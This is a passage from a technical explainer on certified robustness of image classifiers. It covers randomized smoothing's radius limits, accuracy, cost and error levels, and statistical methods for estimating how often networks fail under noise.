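| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 draws, each answer took 0.15 seconds. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 4 become correct labels and 7 become wrong ones. So most of these abstentions are on images that g would get wrong anyway, and using 100 draws loses little accuracy.

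These rates are for ordinary images, and an attacker can raise them. The theorem guarantees only that the leading label keeps more than half of the vote within the certified radius, and PREDICT may need a bigger lead. In the worked example, an attack of length 1 is within the certified radius of 1.145 but could cut the leading label's share from 99% to about 61%. PREDICT would then abstain about 85% of the time with 100 draws, but hardly ever with 10,000.

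An abstention is better than a wrong label, but it can still be a problem for a car that needs to read a sign. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leader keeps a comfortable margin. In the example, the leader keeps at least 75% of the vote out to a distance of 0.81 (0.5 × (2.29 − 0.67)). Within that distance, PREDICT would return a label about 97% of the time, even with 100 draws.

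### The limit on the radius

CERTIFY can't return a radius above a limit set by σ and the number of draws, n. If f gave every image the same label, g would be robust at any distance. But after n unanimous votes, the lower confidence bound on that label's probability is only α^(1/n), so the radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For 100,000 draws and α = 0.001, this is about 3.8σ.

Extra draws raise the limit on the certified radius slowly, because extreme values of a Gaussian are rare. At α = 0.001, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of σ after 40 draws, 2σ after about 300, 3σ after about 5,100, 4σ after about 218,000 and 5σ after about 24 million.

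A much larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 0.95, so a radius of 1 requires a larger σ. The added noise is less of a problem for high-resolution images. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image and cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. A network can do something similar internally, so the larger image can tolerate more noise before its contents become unrecognisable.

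The limit is a fairly weak objection to smoothing. It makes the certified radius smaller than the true one, which errs on the safe side, as a verifier does when it returns "unknown" for a robust network. But it does make smoothing less suited to large attacks than to small ones.

### Accuracy

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the standard image classifier ResNet-50 as the base classifier. The table shows the best noise level for each radius.

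| ℓ2 radius | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 44% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-resolution ImageNet. The percentages count the certificates that CERTIFY issued, a few of which could be false. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this, but it makes little difference. With 49% of 500 images certified at α = 0.001, we can say with 99% confidence that the true figure for those images is at least 48.2%.

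The theorem holds for any f, but the radius is large only if f keeps its label under heavy noise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a 224-by-224 colour image has a typical length of about 194, while the certificate in the worked example covers attacks shorter than 1.145. These noisy images look very different from ordinary photographs, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) show in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certified accuracy drops sharply without such training. They argue, reasonably, that this undermines the claim that smoothing works on networks people already have.

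A later technique restores much of that claim. It places a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise, in front of an existing classifier and treats the pair as f. The theorem still applies, since it sets no conditions on f. Carlini's group used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, as the denoiser, so neither part needed new training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which this combination certifies 62% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.

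Denoisers make mistakes, so a cleaned-up image can differ from the original in ways that confuse the classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore searched for noise that produced especially confusing cleaned-up images and trained the classifier on those images. Certified accuracy rose to 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1, with 79% accuracy on unaltered images. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the choice of images alone could shift each certified figure by around nine points in either direction.

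*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports figures from 500 images and the time each method needs to certify one image on a single A800 graphics processor. The paper's own method, rRCM, trains one network to give similar internal representations to an image and its noisy versions, and then to classify them, so it needs no separate denoiser. DensePure, the slowest method in the table, denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a majority vote.

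| Method | Draws | Time per image | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 method | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% | 37.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% |
| DensePure | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% | 38.4% |
| rRCM-B | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% |
| rRCM-B | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0% | 45.6% |
| rRCM-B-Deep | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 51.2% |

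Results for the same method can differ a lot between studies, so small differences between methods mean little. The diffusion denoiser certifies 41.4% at radius 1 in this table and 54% in the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues. Lei and colleagues reran the method with a classifier they chose themselves, which may account for the gap.

Smoothing certifies considerably more images than the best deductive methods. At radius 1, the smoothed model rRCM-B-Deep certifies 51.2% of ImageNet images, while the Lipschitz network LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. When trained for that radius, LipNeXt correctly labels less than 51.2% of even the unaltered images. Smoothing's advantage seems to be smaller at small radii. At a radius of about 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 41.2%, while Zargarbashi and colleagues report 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet at a looser error level of 0.05.

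### Cost

Smoothing is more accurate but requires much more computation. LipNeXt certifies an image with one run of the network, while the 2019 version of CERTIFY needs 100,100 runs. Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds on the hardware Cohen and colleagues used. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take one GPU about 64 days. At six seconds per image, rRCM-B would need three and a half days.

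Using fewer draws often saves a lot of computation with little loss of certified accuracy. When Lei and colleagues used 10,000 draws instead of 100,000 for rRCM-B, certified accuracy fell by only 0.4 points at both radii. *RRISE* (2026) describes other ways to save computation, such as using fewer draws on easy images or reusing information across related classifiers. All of these methods still have to run the network on noisy copies of each image.

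How much the computing time matters depends on when the user needs the certificate. A developer who wants to know how robust a model is can certify a few hundred test images overnight, but a system that checks incoming images has to certify each one as it arrives. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that if the received image has a certified radius of at least r, and the attacker moved the original by less than r, then the original is inside the certified ball and has the same label. But a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 170 metres during a six-second check. Because the draws are independent, a data centre can spread them over many processors, which a small on-board computer can't do.

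Zargarbashi and colleagues propose to avoid most of this computation by accepting a weaker guarantee. They compute full smoothing certificates for a set of sample images and use them to tune a faster test, such as whether the network's top score exceeds a threshold. The tuning ensures that at most 5% of the time, on average over future images, the test approves an image whose label an attacker has changed. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, the faster test approves 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing, whether or not their labels are correct. It needs 51 runs of the network per image instead of 2,000, and 50 of those are used only to choose the label.

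This proposal gives up one of smoothing's main attractions, which is that CERTIFY limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately, however unusual the image is. The proposed test limits only the average chance, so its errors could all fall on one kind of image, such as stop signs. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that the guarantee does not hold for any particular input or class. A user could reasonably accept that for a photo-sorting service, but it is a poor substitute for a smoothing certificate in a car.

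### Smoothing without sampling

When a program can calculate the vote exactly, smoothing produces a deductive certificate with no α. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels. A Gaussian centred on one side of a flat boundary always has more than half its mass on that side, so g and f are the same classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that the theorem then gives a radius of |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, the exact distance to the boundary.

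Lin and colleagues try to exploit this simplicity in deep networks. Their method runs the network once, treats most of it as linear near the image, and derives an approximate distribution for the scores under noise. It then draws samples from that distribution, which takes far less computation than running the network again, and calculates a confidence bound from them. They report certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. However, their method still uses samples, and the confidence bound covers the approximate distribution, not the network's actual votes. They offer a theoretical argument that the certificates are valid, but the linear approximation assumes small noise, and the noise in smoothing is large. Their certificates are therefore harder to trust than those from CERTIFY.

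A smoothing scheme can count votes exactly instead of estimating them if it uses a limited set of altered inputs rather than Gaussian noise. One such scheme protects against an attacker who can change only a small patch of an image, for instance by putting a sticker on a road sign. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 overlapping vertical strips, each 20 pixels wide, if strips at the right edge continue from the left. A classifier labels each strip separately, and the program counts all 224 votes to find the most common label. A patch 30 pixels wide touches at most 49 strips, so the attacker can move at most 49 votes from the leading label to a rival. If the leader is more than 98 votes ahead, no such patch can change the result.

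Rose and Oprea describe defences against tampered training data that use the same kind of counting. The defender divides the training data into separate parts in a fixed way, trains one classifier on each part, and takes a majority vote. One altered training example can affect only one classifier, so a known number of alterations cannot overturn a large enough majority.

These schemes certify against patches or tampered training examples, but not against every small change in an ℓ2 ball. Gaussian noise has infinitely many possible values, so a program cannot count the classifier's votes on every noisy input. For deep networks, the ℓ2 certificates of Cohen and colleagues therefore still depend on random samples of the noise.

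## The case for estimating how often a network fails

Many faults involve no attacker. Sensor noise, vibration and poor light, for example, alter an image regardless of how the network will respond. For such faults, supporters of statistical estimation argue that the useful question is how often the network fails, rather than whether it can fail. Zhao links worst-case robustness to a system's security, and the rate of failure to its safety and reliability. Smoothing also samples noise, but only to certify a radius for the smoothed classifier g.

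Engineers already express reliability as a failure rate, which they compare with an acceptable limit. For flight-control software, which runs continuously, the rate is failures per hour. For a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, it is the probability that the system fails when needed. A verdict of "not robust" can't be compared with such a limit, because a verifier returns it both for a network that mislabels one noisy image in ten and for one that mislabels one in a billion. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, object that exact solvers treat all violations equally, so a single one-pixel counterexample is enough to class the whole region as not robust. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*,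 add that some adversarial inputs are unsurprising because training is itself a random process, and that what matters is whether there are many.

A calculation shows how different the two questions are. Suppose that near x the margin m is linear and equally sensitive to each of the 50,176 pixels in the grey image. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to r moves every pixel in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. The effects of independent random changes, uniform between −r and r, mostly cancel. The attacker's total effect is √(3 × 50,176) ≈ 388 times the standard deviation of the random total. An attack can therefore succeed easily where random noise would almost never cause a failure.

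### The violation rate

For an input x and a chosen distribution D over the ball around it, the violation rate is

v = P(f(x') ≠ f(x)), with x' drawn from D.

Many papers instead report the probabilistic robustness, 1 − v. D is usually random noise added to each pixel, but some methods use random rotations or shifts of the whole image. Zhao also describes averaging v over the inputs that a system is likely to meet, which gives a failure rate for the whole task.

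Plain Monte Carlo estimation draws n inputs from D, runs the network on each, and reports the share that change label. Its accuracy is usually stated as an (ε, δ) guarantee. In the additive form, the estimate is within ε of v with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality shows that n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) draws are enough for any v. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, that is about 38,000 draws. The guarantee assumes only that the draws are independent and come from D, so it holds for a network of any size or design.

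An additive guarantee is of little use for rare failures. If the failure rate v is one in a million, an estimate of zero is within 0.01 of the truth. A multiplicative guarantee, which puts the estimate within a factor of 1 + ε of v, is more informative but requires many more samples. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within 10%, with 99.9% confidence, plain Monte Carlo needs about 1,100 failures, or about 1.1 billion draws.

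Showing only that v is below some limit takes less computation. For example, if the network passes 100,000 tests in a row, we can say with 99.9% confidence that v is below 7 in 100,000.

### What a clean run can miss

Suppose the inputs on which the network fails have a total probability of one in a million under D. The chance that 100,000 draws miss all of them is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. The bound of 7 in 100,000 is still correct, since one in a million is below it, but the clean run does not show that no failures exist. We would need 6.9 million draws for a 99.9% chance of drawing at least one failing input.

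A failing region can also be wide and still have almost no probability. Suppose the draws are uniform over an ℓ∞ ball around the grey image, and the network fails throughout a smaller box that is 99% as wide in every pixel. The box holds 0.99^50,176 of the ball's volume, or about 1 part in 10^219. No feasible number of draws would hit it, though an attack that follows the gradient might find it quickly. Supporters of estimation can reply that noise from D would never land in the box either, which is a sound reply if D matches the noise the system will actually encounter.

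Testing for very low failure rates is an old problem in software engineering. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates required of such software because it would take far too long. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours would take 6.9 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is nearly 790,000 years, or nearly 800 years with a thousand copies running at once.

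The problem is less severe for noise around a single image, because each test is one run of the network rather than an hour of operation. Cohen and colleagues ran their classifier on about 900 noisy images per second. At that speed, 6.9 billion draws would take about three months. But the result would cover only one image and one kind of noise. A car's failure rate per hour depends on weather, traffic and road surfaces, which a program cannot sample the way it samples noise, so Butler and Finelli's argument applies to it in full.

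### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multi-level splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. Webb and colleagues applied it to neural networks. It uses the margin m, which is positive when the network keeps its label, to measure how close each input is to failure. A typical run goes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and compute their margins.
2. Set a threshold so that the 100 inputs with the lowest margins fall below it. This gives a factor of 0.1.
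3. Discard the other 900 and replace them with copies of the 100. Move each copy by random steps, rejecting any step that takes its margin above the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new inputs until the threshold would be zero or lower. Then count the share of inputs with a margin of zero or less, and multiply it by the earlier factors.

If there are five factors of 0.1 and a tenth of the final inputs fail, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The program uses 6,000 inputs, plus the runs for the random steps, whereas plain Monte Carlo would need a million draws to produce one failure on average.

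This method gives a weaker guarantee. Cohen and colleagues remark that it appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees. One difficulty is that the usual confidence bounds require independent draws, but the later inputs all descend from a few early ones and may not have spread far from them. The method works best if the margin falls gradually towards failure. If most failures lie in an isolated pocket where the margin drops abruptly, the thresholds will lead the search elsewhere, and the estimate could be much too low.

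Splitting is also slow when there are many images to assess, so *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines it with a faster Gaussian approximation. Under small random noise, the margin is a sum of many small effects, so its distribution is close to Gaussian. A modest number of draws gives its mean and standard deviation, and the Gaussian curve then gives the failure rate. If the mean is 4.75 standard deviations above zero, for instance, the rate is about one in a million. But a Gaussian approximation tends to be least reliable far from the mean, where rare failures lie, so the paper uses splitting to correct the estimates.

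### Counting without sampling

If the inputs are strings of bits, the violation rate is the number of failing inputs divided by the number of possible inputs. NPAQ, a tool by Baluta, Shen and colleagues, estimates the number of failing inputs without drawing random inputs. It translates the network and the property into a logical formula whose solutions are the failing inputs. It then divides the solutions at random into many groups of roughly equal size and uses a logic solver to list every solution in one group. If there are 1,024 groups and the listed group contains 50 solutions, the estimated total is 51,200.

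NPAQ guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its count is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. The chance of error, at most δ, comes only from the random grouping. Rare failures are no harder to count than common ones, because the solver searches for solutions directly.

NPAQ's main limit is network size. In tests on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, it solved 97.1% of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each. It handles only binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. It also counts every input equally, so its result is a violation rate only if all inputs are equally likely.

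### Learning from scores as well as labels

Plain Monte Carlo records only whether each label changed, so it can't distinguish a network that barely keeps its label from one that keeps it easily. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepPAC, which also uses the network's scores for the labels. DeepPAC fits a linear function to the differences between these scores on random inputs and finds a λ large enough to cover the fit's error at every sampled input. It then calculates the linear function's worst value over the whole ball, which is easy, and allows for an error of λ. If the original label still leads, DeepPAC classifies the network as robust.

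A linear fit can reveal weaknesses that random draws would miss. In the linear example above, the attacker's best choice is 388 standard deviations from a typical draw, but the fit would still predict the score there. Li, Sun and colleagues report that earlier statistical methods often give radii that are too large, and that DeepPAC gives more precise ones. They tested it on 20 networks, including a version of ResNet-50.

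However, DeepPAC's guarantee for the network itself is statistical. With a stated confidence, the linear function is within λ of the network's score differences on all but a fraction ε of the ball under uniform sampling, so the violation rate is at most ε. The network could still fail at the attacker's best point if that point lies in the remaining fraction.

The guarantee comes from scenario optimization, a technique from control engineering. A program fits a function to a random sample of constraints, and a theorem bounds the fraction of all constraints that the function violates. The number of draws needed grows with the number of unknowns. Fitting all the coefficients at once for a 784-pixel image, with ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence, takes about 160,000 draws. If 688 draws all pass, they give the same bound on the violation rate, so the extra draws serve to provide information about the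 scores.

The SAVER toolbox (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses scenario optimization with one unknown. The user specifies a set of acceptable outputs and a distribution of inputs. SAVER computes how far each sampled output lies outside the set, counting distances inside it as negative, and keeps the largest value. If that value is zero or less, every draw has passed. If it is positive, the set would have to expand by that distance to include every sampled output. To guarantee with 99.9% confidence that at most one output in a thousand falls outside the adjusted set, SAVER calls for 12,510 draws. But 6,905 would be enough, because the method keeps only the largest value and so the calculation for an unbroken run of passes applies.

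SAVER also includes a method that estimates the whole distribution of distances to within 0.001, which takes 3,800,452 draws. In one example, the acceptable outputs form a disc of radius 20,000 and the input distribution produces extreme outliers. The scenario method can shrink the disc only to a radius of about 16,200, because it has to include the most extreme sample. The distribution estimate shrinks it to about 770. But its allowed error of 0.001 is as large as the target failure rate, so up to about 2 outputs in 1,000 could fall outside the smaller disc.

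### Combining sampling with bound propagation

Other methods start from a deductive verifier's linear bounds, which are linear functions that limit the network's output across the whole ball. Zhao describes PROVEN as the first analytical method of this kind. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that random noise pushes the output past the decision boundary. PROVEN benefits from the same cancellation as in the linear example, but it has to assume a noise distribution, and its result is loose when the linear bounds are loose.

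Marzari and colleagues use samples earlier in the calculation. As in the toy network, a verifier needs a range for the input to each ReLU, and a range that is too wide loosens all the later bounds. Their method, PT-LiRPA, runs random inputs through the network and sets each range from the smallest and largest values that reach that ReLU. In their example, a small network has a true output range of −33 to 18.9. Interval propagation gives −56 to 32, ordinary linear bounds give −42 to 24.3, and PT-LiRPA with 10,000 samples gives −34.4 to 24.2.

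The sampled ranges can be too narrow but never too wide, so the final bounds can be wrong. PT-LiRPA's basic guarantee is that, with confidence ψ, the bounds hold on at least a fraction R of the ball under uniform draws. For a single ReLU, Marzari and colleagues calculate the number of draws as ln(1 − ψ) / ln R, which is 4,603 for ψ = 0.99 and R = 0.999. But this formula is correct for only one end of a range, and their guarantee covers both. For both ends, 4,603 draws give about 94% confidence, and 99% confidence requires about 6,600.

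A stronger version of the guarantee covers the whole ball. It widens each range by a multiple of the gap between its two most extreme samples, using a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums. The result assumes that values near the ends of the range follow a particular kind of distribution, and it is exact only as the number of samples approaches infinity.

This version is hard to use on large networks. If each end of each range can be wrong with probability p, the total error for 10,000 ReLUs can reach 20,000p. To keep the total at 1%, p must be one in two million. If the values are evenly spread, the formula then widens each end by about two million times the gap. With 100,000 samples, that is about 20 times the width of the original range. Widening the ranges this much would probably cancel any gain over ordinary bounds.

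Marzari and colleagues report that their method, PT-LiRPA, certifies radii up to 3.31 times as large as PROVEN's and 2.26 times as large as randomized smoothing's, with at least 99% confidence. The comparison with smoothing means little, because smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier g rather than the original network f, which PT-LiRPA certifies. The authors present PT-LiRPA as a complement to deductive verifiers, for cases where those return "unknown".

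### Rates on trained networks

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness on 229 networks, using seven data sets, ten architectures and 13 training methods. The table gives its results for the ResNet-18 architecture on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show how often images that the network labels correctly keep that label under uniform noise. A radius of 0.03 allows each colour value to change by about 8 brightness steps, and a radius of 0.1 by about 25.

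| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Label kept, noise radius 0.03 | Label kept, noise radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 61.7% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 82.3% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 97.0% |

The standard network supports the case for measuring how often a network fails. It fails a worst-case test on every image because attacks always succeed, but mild random noise rarely changes the labels it assigns.

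Training on adversarial examples improved both kinds of robustness, and protected against random noise better than training on random noise did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at random noise. But when Baluta, Shen and colleagues used NPAQ to test two forms of adversarial training on small binarized networks, the trained networks were less robust than the originals.

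The noise columns also favour adversarial training because they leave out images that the network mislabels before any noise is added. If we count those images as failures, the standard network is correct about 92.6% of the time at radius 0.03, compared with 83.5% for the adversarially trained network. At radius 0.1, however, the standard network is correct 58.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the adversarially trained one. Although an attacker could defeat the standard network every time, a user who expects only mild noise might reasonably prefer it.

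### The choice of distribution

The main weakness of a violation rate is that it depends on D, which somebody has to choose. At the same radius of 0.1, uniform noise changes the standard network's label 38.3% of the time and Gaussian noise changes it 55.8% of the time. The network trained on adversarial examples is much less sensitive to the choice of noise, with violation rates of 3.4% and 5.5%.

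Real disturbances may also differ from all the standard distributions. The cancellation in the linear example relies on each pixel changing independently. Motion blur and lighting changes alter neighbouring pixels together, so their effects may cancel much less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* that the person assessing a network is supposed to justify a distribution for each application, but rarely has the information to do so.

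One proposed method reports the lowest robustness over a set of possible noise distributions. It estimates this by training a small network to produce noise that lowers the classifier's margin. The noise is drawn from a mixture of Gaussians at low resolution, enlarged to the size of the image and kept within an ℓ∞ limit. The method then measures how often the classifier keeps its correct labels when this noise is added to test images. Tests covered four architectures on three data sets. At a radius of 16/255, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept its correct labels 97.2% of the time under uniform noise and 76.3% under the learned noise. For a larger network on Tiny ImageNet, the figure fell from 96.2% to 59.9%. Part of the drop may come from the enlargement, which makes neighbouring pixels change together.

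These results show that uniform noise can make a network look much safer than it is under other noise of the same size. But Wang and colleagues prove that if the set includes every distribution, the lowest robustness equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions always returns an adversarial example. The user therefore has to choose a set that is large enough to include the real noise but small enough to exclude distributions like that one. The training procedure doesn't help with this choice, because it uses the classifier's responses, not measurements of real disturbances.

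The estimate can also be higher than the true minimum. Noise that ignores the image is a special case of noise that may depend on it, so the minimum for image-dependent noise can't be higher than the minimum for noise that ignores the image. At 16/255, however, Wang and colleagues measured 84.2% for image-dependent noise and 73.3% for noise that ignores the image, so their image-dependent estimate was at least 10.9 points too high. An incomplete search, like a failed attack, makes the network look more robust than it is, although Wang and colleagues call their estimates conservative and the estimates are lower than the figures for uniform noise.

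Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object more broadly that a probabilistic claim needs a tolerated failure rate and a confidence level, both of which require justification and make the result harder to interpret. Supporters can answer that safety engineers already set such limits for other equipment. Zhao accepts that the link to those limits is incomplete, because there is no established method for converting a network's violation rate into a failure rate for a whole system. The distribution would have to reflect the system's operating conditions, and the definition of a failure would have to match the errors that matter in use. A manufacturer that has measured its camera's noise can meet part of this requirement. Without such measurements, a violation rate describes only how the network responds to noise that somebody chose.

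## How to read the failure probability

Suppose a user runs CERTIFY, the smoothing program of Cohen and colleagues, many times on the same image, with fresh noise each time. An error level of α = 0.001 means that, in the long run, at most one run in 1,000 issues a false certificate. A certificate gives a label and a radius, and it is false if the smoothed classifier g returns a different label somewhere within that radius. The other runs issue true certificates or abstain. This limit holds for every image and every base classifier.

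The failure probability α is different from both the chance that an attack succeeds and the violation rate, which is the share of inputs in the ball that are harmful. If a smoothing certificate is true, no change shorter than the radius alters g's label, so the violation rate for g is zero and no attack within the radius can succeed. If the certificate is false, an attacker still has to find a change that works, and α does not measure how many harmful inputs the ball contains.

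The error level α limits the share of runs that issue a false certificate, counting all runs, including those that abstain. Someone holding a certificate wants to know the share of issued certificates that are false, which can be much larger. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that confidence intervals give no guarantee after the fact about any individual estimate, so α is not the probability that a particular certificate is false.

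### From the error level to the chance of a false certificate

Fix a radius r, and let π be the share of images at which g really is robust to that radius. Let the power w be the chance that CERTIFY certifies such an image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a certificate is false is at most

α(1 − π) / (α(1 − π) + wπ).

Suppose CERTIFY has an error level of 0.001 and a power of 0.9, and half of all images are robust. Out of 100,000 images, it certifies about 45,000 of the 50,000 robust ones and at most about 50 of the others, so at most about 0.1% of its certificates are false. Now suppose the error level is still 0.001, but the power is 0.1 and only 1% of images are robust. CERTIFY then certifies about 100 of the 1,000 robust images and up to about 99 of the other 99,000, so about half of its certificates could be false.

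| Robust images (π) | Power (w) | Chance that a certificate is false, α = 0.001 | The same, α = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | up to 0.1% | up to 1 in 900 million |
| 10% | 0.5 | up to 1.8% | up to 1 in 56 million |
| 1% | 0.1 | up to 50% | up to 1 in a million |

The last column assumes that the power stays the same, though in practice it would fall slightly.

The same calculation applies when mathematicians use a randomized test to check whether a large number is prime. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, does this calculation for the Miller–Rabin test, in which a prime passes every round and any other number passes each round with probability at most 1/4. After k passes, the probability that the number is not prime is at most 4⁻ᵏ times the prior odds against its being prime. If those odds were a million to one, 25 passes would be enough to bring the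 probability below one in a billion. Someone with a sceptical prior therefore needs a smaller error level, which is easy to achieve in both primality testing and smoothing.

Nobody knows π or w for a real classifier, but we can limit the share of false certificates without them. On average, at most a fraction α of all images receive a false certificate, so if a fraction C receive any certificate, at most about α/C of the certificates are false. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, at least 49% of images received a certificate at radius 0.5, so at most about 0.2% of those certificates should be false. At radius 3, the figure was 12%, so the limit is about 0.8%. In the bad case above, CERTIFY would certify only about 0.2% of images, so a very low certification rate is a sign that many of the certificates may be false.

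This limit is an average over a collection of images, but an attacker can choose images from outside it. If an attacker submits only images at which g is not robust, π is zero and every certificate issued is false. Even so, CERTIFY issues a false certificate in at most one run in 1,000, because α applies to each image separately.

### Why the actual error is usually smaller

If the user fixes the radius in advance, the chance of error is close to α only when the true vote share is almost exactly at the threshold. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of 84.1%. If the true share is at that threshold and g changes its label just beyond the radius, 100,000 draws produce a false certificate in about one run in 1,000. The rate falls to about one in 100,000 runs when the true share is 84.0%, and to less than one in 10³⁰ when it is 83%.

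CERTIFY normally calculates the radius from the estimated vote, so it can return a radius that is too large on almost any image, but the excess is nearly always tiny. If the true share is 99% and σ is 0.5, the theorem supports a radius of 1.163. At most one run in 1,000 returns a larger radius, and fewer than one in a million returns a radius more than 1% larger.

An overshoot also does no harm unless g changes its label in the small gap between the two radii. The theorem covers the worst case, a network with a flat boundary. Every overshoot gives a false certificate for a linear base classifier, which has such a boundary, but none could for the classifier described earlier whose true radius is infinite. Deep networks presumably lie between the two. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tries to certify more of the true radius by using information about the classifier's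 local Lipschitz continuity. Larger certified radii are useful, but they leave less room for estimation errors.

The standard Clopper-Pearson confidence bound is also conservative, in that it errs less than a fraction α of the time for some vote shares. After n draws the vote count can take only n + 1 values, so the bound can't be tuned to err at a rate of exactly α for every possible share. Voráček points out that it never errs when the true share is above α^(1/n), because even a unanimous vote gives a bound no higher than that. With 100 draws and α = 0.001, the bound never errs when the true share is above 93.3%.

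Voráček removes this slack by adding a random number W, chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. With two draws, α = 0.05 and a true share of 50%, the ordinary lower bound is at most 0.224, so it never exceeds the true share. The randomized bound exceeds it when both draws pass and W is below 0.2, which has a probability of 25% × 20%, or exactly 5%. Voráček proves that no valid bound for this problem is tighter.

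The randomized bound also shows how little one can learn from α about a particular certificate. After a unanimous vote, the bound is (α/W)^(1/n). Once in 1,000 such votes, W is below α, the bound reaches 1, and the certified radius is infinite unless the software caps it. The long-run error rate is still at most α, but anyone who saw W would know that the infinite radius came from W and not from the network.

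### Many certificates

Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. At α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 10. If every image had the full 0.1% error rate, the chance of at least one false certificate would be above 99.99%.

A few incorrect certificates have little effect on a certified accuracy figure, and the correction that Cohen and colleagues derive for them is small. A manufacturer who publishes a list of certified images and claims that all of them are robust needs more protection against such errors.

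The usual remedy is the union bound, by which the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. To certify m images with a total error level of α, the user runs each at α/m. For 10,000 images and a total of 0.001, each certificate needs an error level of 10⁻⁷. With 100,000 draws, this lowers the largest possible radius from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The union bound holds even if the program uses the same noise for every image. Errors might then cluster, which would invalidate the accuracy correction because it assumes independent runs.

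Zargarbashi and colleagues use the union bound to calibrate the most heavily sampled version of their faster test. They divide a total error level of 0.001 among up to 500 calibration images, which leaves two in a million for each. Most published tables of certified accuracy omit this adjustment. Such tables are reasonable for comparing methods, but they do not support a claim about every certificate behind them.

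### Stopping when the result looks good

A user can invalidate the stated error level by rerunning CERTIFY until it issues a certificate. On an image where each run errs with probability 0.001, ten attempts raise the chance of a false certificate to about 1%, and 693 attempts raise it to 50%. A developer can also raise the error level unintentionally. Certifying an image at three noise levels and reporting only the largest radius gives three chances to err, so the error level is up to 0.003.

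Choosing the number of draws after looking at the votes is a subtler mistake. Suppose 100,000 draws give a radius just short of the target, and the user draws another 100,000 and recalculates the bound as if 200,000 had been planned from the start. Voráček explains that the first calculation already uses the whole allowed failure probability, leaving none for the second. If someone recalculated an ordinary bound after every draw from the 100th to the 100,000th, the bound would exceed the true share at least once in about 3% of attempts (on a Gaussian approximation), which is thirty times the stated level. If the checking continued forever, the bound would be certain to exceed the true share at some point.

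Using a fixed number of draws also wastes computation. Ten draws out of 100,000 may be enough to show that an image cannot be certified, which makes the rest unnecessary.

Confidence sequences solve both problems. A confidence sequence gives a new bound after every draw, and with probability at least 1 − α all the bounds are correct at once. The user can stop whenever the result is clear, or keep sampling, without invalidating the guarantee.

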